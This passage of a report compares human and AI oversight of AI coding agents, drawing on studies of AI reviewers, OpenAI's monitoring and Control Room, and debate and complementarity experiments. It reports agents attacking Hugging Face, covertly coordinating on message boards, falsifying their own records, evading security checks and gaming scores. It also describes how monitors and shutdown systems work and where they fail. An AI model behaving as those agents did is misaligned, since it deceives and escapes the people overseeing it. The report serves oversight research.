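In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. The human figures come from an earlier study, which weakens the comparison because the correlation depends heavily on the choice of questions. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

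A second AI whose mistakes partly overlap with the first one's could still add more than a distracted person who approves nearly everything. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the AI allowed. A second AI would catch about 45 of them if it corrected the first one's mistakes at the rate in the example above, 31 out of 80. This is only a rough estimate, because that rate comes from a different task.

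New hazards might reverse that result. Models trained on similar text may all be unfamiliar with the same hazard, and their errors would then be most correlated where a second opinion matters most. People have a different weakness, which is that they miss commands they don't read, but a person who reads the command and knows the project has information that no extra copy of a model has.

### Noticing which result matters

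Someone investigating an incident has to doubt the first explanation that fits and work out which of many odd details is important. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested AI models on something close to this, using its own staff's work. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standard it applies to employees.

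*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one failure from that round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An AI investigating an incident could similarly mistake a fault in its own search for a fact about the agents.

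*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is worrying if they are used as reviewers. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the standard on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that chose an AI investigator by benchmark scores might therefore not get the model best suited to the work.

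These results are relevant to learning and, to a lesser extent, anticipating, but they are indirect evidence because nobody asked the models to review an agent. The people who set the standard also do the jobs, and there is no score for how often their own first drafts would pass. The models are also improving quickly. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both scored 65%, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time.

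### What would a fair test of surprise look like?

The closest thing so far to a test of how an AI reviewer handles surprises is Apollo Research's second round of attacks on Claude Code's reviewer. Anthropic had never seen these attacks. It reports that the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that a company can learn from outside testers and apply what it learns to every copy of its reviewer. But the attacks were new examples of known kinds of danger, such as leaking data, and the test didn't include human reviewers for comparison.

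Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the AI reviewer switched on. This is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it seems, because even without it, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

It is hard to test reviewers with real surprises because once researchers publish one, companies can write a rule for it or train on it. METR put about two-thirds of its transcripts online in October 2025 and held back the rest for this reason. A newer model that does well on the public transcripts may have been trained on them.

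A company could use real incidents to test how well its AI reviewer handles surprises. It would freeze a copy of the reviewer and its rules, then wait for an incident that none of the rules described. It would give the frozen reviewer the record up to the point where the damage began, and give the same record to people who had not heard about the case. For example, few lists of agent misconduct probably included a secret message board before July 2026, so a reviewer frozen before then that flagged the board would have shown some ability to handle surprises. The company would have to test people before the incident reached the news, or use incidents it had kept private.

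To give the human reviewers a fair chance too, some should be developers working on their own projects and some should be doing part of the work themselves, because both the pilots and Bainbridge's operators noticed most when they were involved. The test would also need plenty of strange but harmless events, so that a reviewer couldn't win by objecting to anything unfamiliar.

The scoring should count referrals separately from catches and misses. A reviewer that can't tell what a command would do, but refers it because it looks odd, has handled the surprise well, provided it doesn't refer everything. The reviewers in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* can already mark a transcript as a "tough call", so these referrals would be easy to count.

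The number of different surprises matters more than the number of participants. Testing a thousand people on the same hazard shows how much people vary, but almost nothing about how well they would cope with the next hazard. Researchers would need about 90 different surprises per reviewer to distinguish one that catches 50% of surprises from one that catches 70%. Few companies will have that many unexplained incidents in a year, so several would probably have to pool their records.

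Researchers should then sort the results by how closely each hazard resembles those in the reviewer's rules. If the extra share of hazards that people catch rises well above half a percentage point as hazards become less familiar, resilience engineers are right about what automation removes. If it stays near half a point even for the least familiar hazards, and even when people are actively involved in the work, a company loses very little by taking them out of routine approvals.

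## How frontier AI companies use AI to watch AI

The leading AI companies now generate far more agent work than their staff could read. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. A developer who used to spend ten minutes a day rereading new code would now need seven and a half hours. Greenblatt and two colleagues report that research adds to the volume, with a set of cybersecurity tests that OpenAI started on July 8, 2026 launching tens of thousands of agents.

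When AI companies monitor their AI agents, other AI models do nearly all the reading. By mid-2026, a reasoning model was monitoring about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, with a delay of about half an hour, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. At Anthropic, AI stages flag, filter and summarise what agents do inside the company, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week. Those people depend on the AI stages for which cases they see and what they learn about them.

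Anthropic also uses Claude Code's automated reviewer by default for all its own work with the program. It has described three actions that the reviewer blocked during this internal use. One would have published an internal report on a public site, another would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips, and the third would have granted full administrative control when someone had asked only for read access to billing. An engineer could have listed all three hazards in advance. Because Anthropic chose the examples, they show that the reviewer can prevent serious accidents but not how many it lets through.

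OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon drive most security work, including defence against other models, which would let safeguards grow along with capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns, however, that if AI systems help build the monitors, tests and logs that later check AI systems, oversight stops being an independent safeguard and becomes another target for a model to attack. The review also criticises Google DeepMind for assuming that AI agents inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as its employees do. It considers weaker oversight more likely, because human review doesn't grow with AI output and people check less as they come to trust the AI.

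### From a flag to a halt

Before July 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Even an excellent AI reviewer can't catch problems in a run it doesn't monitor. OpenAI widened the coverage after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a set of tests.

In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find that the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

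OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that tracks the jobs running a model across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), explains that a monitor sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop, and the software refuses that job's next request for model output. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for model output until the service returns.

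Together with the rules from August, this gives the following limits:

| Step | Who acts | OpenAI's target or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert once suspicious activity surfaces | AI monitors | 30 minutes |
| Decide whether it is a false alarm | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes, then pause |
| Stop the model's output | Control Room | 35 seconds |

If every step of a case took its full allowance, the agent would have about an hour, as long as OpenAI's model once needed to find a hole in its sandbox. Control Room accounts for only 35 seconds of that hour. But monitors can now pause a high-risk job themselves, which skips the half hour people would have had to consider it. By Bainbridge's standard this is a good decision to automate, since a mistaken pause wastes little more than computing time.

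Stopping a model's output may not stop the programs it has already started. In July, a program that one agent had started was still posting messages hours after the agent's record ended, although the record may have been incomplete.

The chain also starts with a flag, so it can respond only to what the monitors pick up. But some flags take very little understanding to raise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that models in research train without internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet. That alarm should work even if the model gets out by a route nobody imagined, as long as the detector picks up the connection. A rule against crossing a boundary can therefore catch some unexpected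 behaviour that a list of bad behaviours would miss.

### Failures that testing missed

OpenAI also learns from failures in use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company released to a limited internal group. The model behaved in unwanted ways that tests before release had not revealed. In some cases each step looked acceptable, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was getting around a restriction.

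OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and built a monitor that reads the work from start to finish. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored access.

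That covers responding and learning, and people made the main decisions in both. But the replay is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle an unforeseen failure, because OpenAI already knew about these failures and had built the monitor to catch them. The company published this account on July 20, twelve days after launching the tests in which its agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Its lessons from the earlier failures did not prevent this one in a different setting.

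In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pause but argues that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI answers that no fixed set of tests can match real use, so limited release has to supplement testing. Both can be right, because gradual release works as long as the first example of each new failure is small enough to survive, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

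### How safeguards could weaken without breaking

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how an AI company could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop its coding agents' changes even if every safeguard worked as designed. They built a model of a typical AI company from public documents and applied three methods that safety engineers use for complex systems, including one that Hollnagel developed.

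Companies' published documents describe access limits, sandboxes and monitors in some detail, but they are vaguer about who is in charge. The researchers found nobody named as having the authority to pause or restrict a model, or as responsible for keeping the safeguards' rules up to date. One named role could put a model into temporary use before an audit, but no named role could withdraw it. The companies may have people who do these jobs but aren't named in the documents. OpenAI has since named the teams that must pause a suspicious job, which closes one of the gaps.

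Carlucci and colleagues also describe four ways in which ordinary use could wear the safeguards down:

- The same policies govern the agents' permissions, the review of their code and the monitor's thresholds. Under pressure to work faster, a company may loosen all of these a little at a time, until a problem that gets past one gets past the rest.
- A new model behaves differently from its first day, while the monitor still applies expectations that suited the old one.
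- Agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation that reviewers treat as normal. An agent's consistent mistake can then end up in the tests that should catch it.
- A human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

The first of these resembles Cook and Rasmussen's marginal creep, except that here several margins shrink together. The last is a point in favour of automation, because Claude Code's reviewer never sees the agent's explanations, while people reviewing code usually do.

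All four patterns are hypotheses. The researchers worked from companies' accounts of themselves, which describe work as imagined, and used a language model to suggest some of the patterns. To test them, they want companies to give auditors figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity. The last figure would come close to measuring Woods's capacity for manoeuvre, which Moerman and colleagues found no way to measure.

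### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic has published one comparison of manual and automatic approval in real use. The company used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

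Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Automatic approval also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety system flags each kind. An invented example shows how much this could matter:

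| | Manual approval | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here both modes do the same amount of harm, and the difference comes entirely from the flagging. That could happen if the safety system flags sessions in which the AI reviewer blocked something dangerous, which would add many harmless sessions to the right-hand column. Automatic approval would be the more harmful mode per session only if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often. But automatic sessions tend to run longer, which gives each more chances to go wrong, so a comparison per action might favour automatic approval even more.

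The grading could also make the AI reviewer look better than it is. If the grading model, like the reviewer, tends to infer consent that users didn't give, it will score the harm as something the user requested, and the session won't count toward the 2.4%. People could check this by regrading a sample of the sessions without seeing the model's scores.

Anthropic also did not assign users to a mode at random. Before August, users had to opt in to automatic approval. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for changes to production systems. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents because more of those sessions affected something important. Users who switched early may also have been more skilled or given the agent clearer instructions.

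Anthropic could make a better comparison, because the new default it introduced in August did not at first apply to its largest business customers. If the new default makes sessions safer, serious harm per thousand sessions should have fallen among individuals and teams in the following weeks and stayed about the same among those customers. To check this, Anthropic would need to sample sessions at random instead of starting from flagged ones. A random sample might also include kinds of harm that the safety system doesn't recognise, which the present figures leave out.

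For now, the figures are modest evidence for automated responses to known hazards. They come from people's own projects and are consistent with the experiment on planted commands, where the AI reviewer had a much larger advantage.

### What experienced users do instead of approving

Whether people lose their part in oversight when they stop approving each action depends on what they do instead. In a study of how people use its agents, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in reply to a message.)

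Adaptive capacity here seems to have moved from checking in advance to watching and stepping in. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, describes a similar pattern. Developers refine a plan with the agent over several rounds. While it works, they may read its reasoning and watch its commands, and stop it if something looks badly wrong. Afterwards they review the result, then correct the agent or fix the code by hand. But they don't watch all the time, and while they wait, some supervise other agents and others do something unrelated.

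The rise in interruptions may overstate how much more oversight users provide as they gain experience. Without permission prompts, users have to interrupt to stop an action they could otherwise have refused, so some interruptions may replace refusals. People also interrupt because they have changed their minds or dislike the agent's style. And those who use a program long enough to become experienced may have been more attentive from the start. To measure how much protection has moved from prompts to interruptions, Anthropic could plant harmless imitations of dangerous behaviour in the sessions of both groups and count who steps in before it finishes.

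Moving the check also changes which hazards people can catch. Someone watching an agent can notice that it has misunderstood the task and spent ten minutes on the wrong files, but can't interrupt a deletion that takes a second. Automatic approval therefore makes users depend more on the AI reviewer to stop sudden, irreversible actions, though users may still catch problems that build up slowly.

Under the new default, newcomers start where experienced users ended up. If answering prompts taught people what agents tend to get wrong, newcomers will have to learn it some other way, but they lose nothing if it only taught people to click yes. Anthropic could compare how often people who started before and after the change interrupt the agent after the same number of sessions.

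### Three people and an unfamiliar incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation coordinated with one another and attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, and two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved and why. OpenAI had not yet given outside evaluators a lasting place inside the company. Their report describes in unusual detail how people and AI can share the work when an event falls outside any plan.

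The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and many running to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore relied on copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of further copies. The copies searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

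The investigators' most valuable contribution was probably to check whether the evidence they had received was complete. On the first visit OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. On the second visit they took 100 random messages between agents and had an AI analyst try to trace each one to its sender. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search. This time the analyst traced 99 of 100 messages to their senders.

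Most of the evidence came from the later visits, which changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records as small experiments. An earlier AI search for deception had missed this. After follow-up work turned up examples, the investigators added a search for tampering, which found 96 affected transcripts but missed at least one case they already knew about.

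Spot checks worked well when there was an independent answer to compare with. For example, the AI analysts had reconstructed when each action took place, and their times were within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. People also caught some plain errors, though not quickly. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

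The checks worked badly for questions of meaning, because a short passage of an agent's reasoning made little sense without the pages around it. Checking a summary properly meant rereading much of what the AI had read. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to the AI analysts, and they expect that errors remain.

The investigators were particularly worried about bias, because the AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful change as a harmless one, and the AI analyst's account did not make the deceit clear. A second AI analyst, asked to review the matter, moved the conclusion further from the truth by suggesting that the first had been too harsh, since other agents had approved the action. A person had to point out that those agents were also attackers, so their approval did not excuse it.

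This is a likely case of shared failure because both analysts were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also copies of it. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. A model from another company would have been a useful extra check, though the studies of AI judges suggest it would have shared some of the same errors.

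The investigators were also short of time to read what the AI had found. They say they did not get through much of the final analysis for three of the twelve searches, including one on how agents had evaded security checks. The AI could search faster than three people could take in the results, so even with almost unlimited help, the investigators were close to the limit of what they could handle.

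Of the four abilities, people mainly supplied learning. They decided which questions mattered, noticed that the evidence was incomplete and recognised when an explanation was too favourable to the agents. They also did some anticipating when they chose which kinds of misconduct to look for. The AI did most of the monitoring, after the fact. The investigation played no part in the response, because Hugging Face had cut the agents off by July 13. OpenAI researchers said models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, so live monitoring seems to have been a weak point.

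In this case, AI-assisted oversight coped with a surprise, though it took two extra visits and a great deal of computing. The case can't show that people were necessary, because nobody tested whether an AI in charge of the inquiry would have asked for the missing transcripts, and the investigators were judging their own contribution as well as the AI's. They think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but nobody had that much time. They also depended on OpenAI for access and for permission to publish some details, and OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the scope of their inquiry.

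*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a much smaller case, in which one person used AI to build and check a software platform. Trying out the product worked well for checking anything the person could see directly. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, the completeness of monitoring and automatic recovery, where the only evidence came from other software. The extra AI reviewers were useful, but their reports could not serve as proof. The study recommends asking what an AI supervisor observed, what its report supports and how much authority it should have. The July investigators asked the first question about their own evidence when they traced the 100 messages.

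### Will the evidence last?

The July investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) examines how long overseers will have access to both. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They conclude that current oversight relies on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them, and that newer methods are not ready to replace current ones.

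The report identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Models may stop reasoning in text that people can read, or may store memories in a form that only machines can use. Some already recognise tests and change their behaviour, which undermines audits. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some of the loss could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on. However, in a personal comment on the report, Jordan Taylor (2026) calls today's oversight pretty decent.

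The experts disagreed on several points that affect how far companies can rely on AI reviewers:

| Disagreement | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Will models come to reason in hidden internal states instead of text? | Whether reviewers keep what is now their most informative evidence |
| Is it enough to watch a model's actions and block or reverse the suspicious ones? | Whether companies can rely on safeguards during use, or need stronger evidence beforehand that the model itself is safe |
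| Do staged temptations show how a model would really behave? | How much weight audits before release can bear |
| If developers train a model to be honest and open about its reasoning, will it stay that way in real use? | Whether a model's own reports can support oversight |

The answer to the second question probably varies with the hazard, since METR's monitors needed the agent's reasoning much more to catch sandbagging than to catch cheating. In the July incident, actions alone would have revealed the attack. The reasoning helped the investigators work out the attack's purpose, which seems to have been mainly to learn how the test was scored.

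This evidence about monitoring and anticipation is informed opinion rather than measurement. The likelihoods in the report are its authors' own estimates, and "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance. Experts who study oversight may also be quicker than others to see threats to it.

This doesn't justify replacing AI reviewers with people, who can't read hidden reasoning either. But an AI reviewer might keep reporting no problems after the text it reads has stopped reflecting what the model is doing. Someone has to measure how informative the text still is to notice this, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and publish such changes.

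They also recommend investing in fallbacks. In May they wrote that simple detectors that read a model's internal activity were just coming into use. By August, OpenAI had made such detectors the first stage of its monitoring. They could still give a warning if models stopped reasoning in readable text, but the AI investigators in the next stages would have less evidence to work with.

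## Proposals for dividing oversight between people and AI

In the July investigation, AI analysts searched the records while three people decided what to ask and challenged the answers. They had to improvise this division of labour after the event. Companies, researchers and regulators have proposed other arrangements that an organisation could set up in advance, and some have now been tested.

### Sending people the cases the AI finds hard

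Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. It relies on complementarity, the idea that people and AI could do better together than either could separately if they make different mistakes. The proposal mainly concerns the ability to monitor.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini model. Paid raters and an AI fact-checker each judged whether a sentence was accurate. The AI checked every sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the raters' majority vote.

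| Who decided | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|
| People, on every sentence | 80.6% |
| AI, on every sentence | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

On the doubtful sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so using people's verdicts there added about 30 correct ones. Each sentence needed five or six ratings, which at the raters' usual speed took roughly 60 hours in total, or two hours per added correct verdict. The same people would have done worse than the AI alone if they had decided every sentence.

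The raters' accuracy also depended on what they were shown. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Search results and quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Some of the gain in the last row may come from practice, because people who had taken part before could return. In a later round, individual raters working without help scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

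Tests on more varied work have been less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and got 69.3% of answers right, against 68.9% for the model alone. The model's confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so it was a poor guide to which questions people should answer.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared groups of three human raters with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 items from safety work, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Knowing which to believe each time would have raised accuracy from 65.3%, for Sonnet alone, to 78.0%. But the methods for choosing between them did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever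 source was better overall.

The 12.7% probably overstates what people knew. The raters were right on 37% of Sonnet's errors, but random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right on half of them. Some of the raters' correct answers may also have been guesses, which nobody can use because nothing distinguishes the correct guesses from the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which models did poorly, which left people more to correct than they might find in ordinary work. But the raters came from a general online pool, and specialists might know more.

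AI help reduced the number of corrections. In one version, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of them.

| Raters' accuracy | Where that AI was right | Where that AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help (compared with Sonnet) | about 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's three candidates | about 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
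| Without help (compared with Gemini) | about 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's partial answers | about 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

People who agree with the AI more often, including when it is wrong, are less useful as a second check. A company that looked only at the last column would miss this and conclude that Gemini's help worked. On detailed unsafe plans for agents, raters recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove the help caused the change, but Jain's team had found the same pattern when raters saw the AI's verdict.

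### Letting models criticise each other

A person who cannot check a long proof or program may still be able to tell whether an objection to it is sound. Two proposals rely on this. In critique, one model looks for flaws in another's work. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner.

In most human oversight of AI, however, a person accepts or rejects one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to "consultancy", the comparison condition in debate experiments, where a single consultant argues for an answer that may be wrong. In earlier experiments, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate, often because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

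Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with 507 people and claims about little-known technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Among judges who read a debate, the share who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy was highest when several judges' votes were weighted and combined, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

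These gains are real, but accuracy started low, given that guessing would score 50%. Their size is uncertain because the experiments averaged only about a hundred people each. Debate also helped less in Jain's fact-checking study, where raters who saw AI arguments for opposing sides did no better than those with no help. Those raters could search the web themselves and saw only one round of argument, whereas Carro's judges read three rounds on topics they knew little about.

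Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a weaker AI judge reward a Google model for solving mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training went on. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy by two percentage points and kept it there for much longer. The critic needed a word limit because it otherwise won nearly every time by writing at length, but the limit also stopped it from explaining complicated errors fully.

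Debate has two weaknesses as a defence against surprises. First, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which debate did best, but overseers succeeded less often in every game as the system they oversaw grew stronger. Second, a debate can expose a hazard only if one debater notices it and has a reason to mention it. Both debaters in these studies were copies of one model, so they could easily overlook the same thing.

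### AI researchers under human direction

AI agents could also do some of the anticipating and learning, by inventing and testing safety methods while people set the goals. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a trial in which a strong model had to learn from a weaker one, as future models may have to learn from people. The training was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

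The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on programming. But it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system. Some agents had also gamed the score, including one that ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer. Anthropic's researchers caught this and disqualified the results.

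In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced all ten, including on a test the agents had never seen. These methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

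That contest favoured the agents because each person submitted one idea after at most eight hours and could not revise it, while the agents tried dozens or hundreds of methods per fault and kept the best. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that researchers at leading companies might do better with more time and resources. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, but the true rate could be higher. The AI that approved the agents' code was a copy of the same model.

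People still chose the faults and the tests that measured them, and the published results give little evidence on whether AI could do that part. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think the danger lies in that part. Deciding whether a good test score means that a model is safe takes judgement, and people judge such questions unreliably. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Even if many studies agree, they may all share one mistaken assumption, just as the panels of AI judges shared errors.

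Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without an experiment, and they acknowledge that human research has similar faults. Still, their point is especially relevant to adaptive capacity, because nobody can build a benchmark for a surprise until someone has noticed it. Agents that are excellent at lowering a score free researchers to look for dangers that nobody is scoring yet, provided the company does not cut those researchers' jobs.

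### Keeping overseers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues want to protect the people who oversee AI as well as improve their decisions. They suggest that developers could make users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, ask users what assumption their approval rests on, or group related actions so that people review a complete piece of work. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and prevent people from giving approvals that benefit them.

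They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses them might need a rest or retraining. This would measure attention directly and might also improve it, since people watch better when there is something to find. The drawback is that it puts reviewers under surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge employees, who would then concentrate on finding the planted errors.

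They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. The objection has some support in Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more often than newcomers do.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these help, but say that tired people don't read them, and a persuasive explanation can mislead. The raters who did worse after seeing the AI's reasoning bear this out.
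- **Well-aligned AI will not need overseers.** They say nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on users' approval is only as good as the users' judgement.

Their paper does not test the proposals. Among the studies here, the best measurement of the effect of practice is the rise in Jain's raters' unaided scores from 75.1% to 82.7%. Even that rise may partly reflect which raters returned, since the two rounds did not follow a fixed group.

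Other industries have tried similar schemes for longer, but mostly haven't measured their effect on people. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. In the tests of 747 pilots, hand-flying skills had lasted better than skills in navigating and diagnosing faults, so practice sessions should cover navigation and diagnosis as well. For a person overseeing AI, the equivalent would be to reconstruct an agent's work and find the fault, rather than to write code by hand.

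Software companies rehearse failures. Netflix became known for Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random so that engineers have to build services that survive it. These drills expose faults in the system and give staff experience of recovery. To find out how much the drills improve staff's ability to recover from failures, a company would have to run them with some teams and not others, then compare how the teams handle an unannounced fault of a new kind.

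OHS Online's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an opinion article for workplace-safety managers, recommends rehearsing without AI and asks what a company could do if its AI were unavailable for thirty days, but it gives no data. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors found fewer growths on days without AI, which is a warning against relying on occasional days of this kind.

A company could run such a drill while keeping its systems protected. The AI reviewer would still block commands, but the company would hide its verdicts from selected staff, who would judge the same commands themselves. This would take little besides their time and would show whether they could still do the job.

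### Legal duties and outside evaluators

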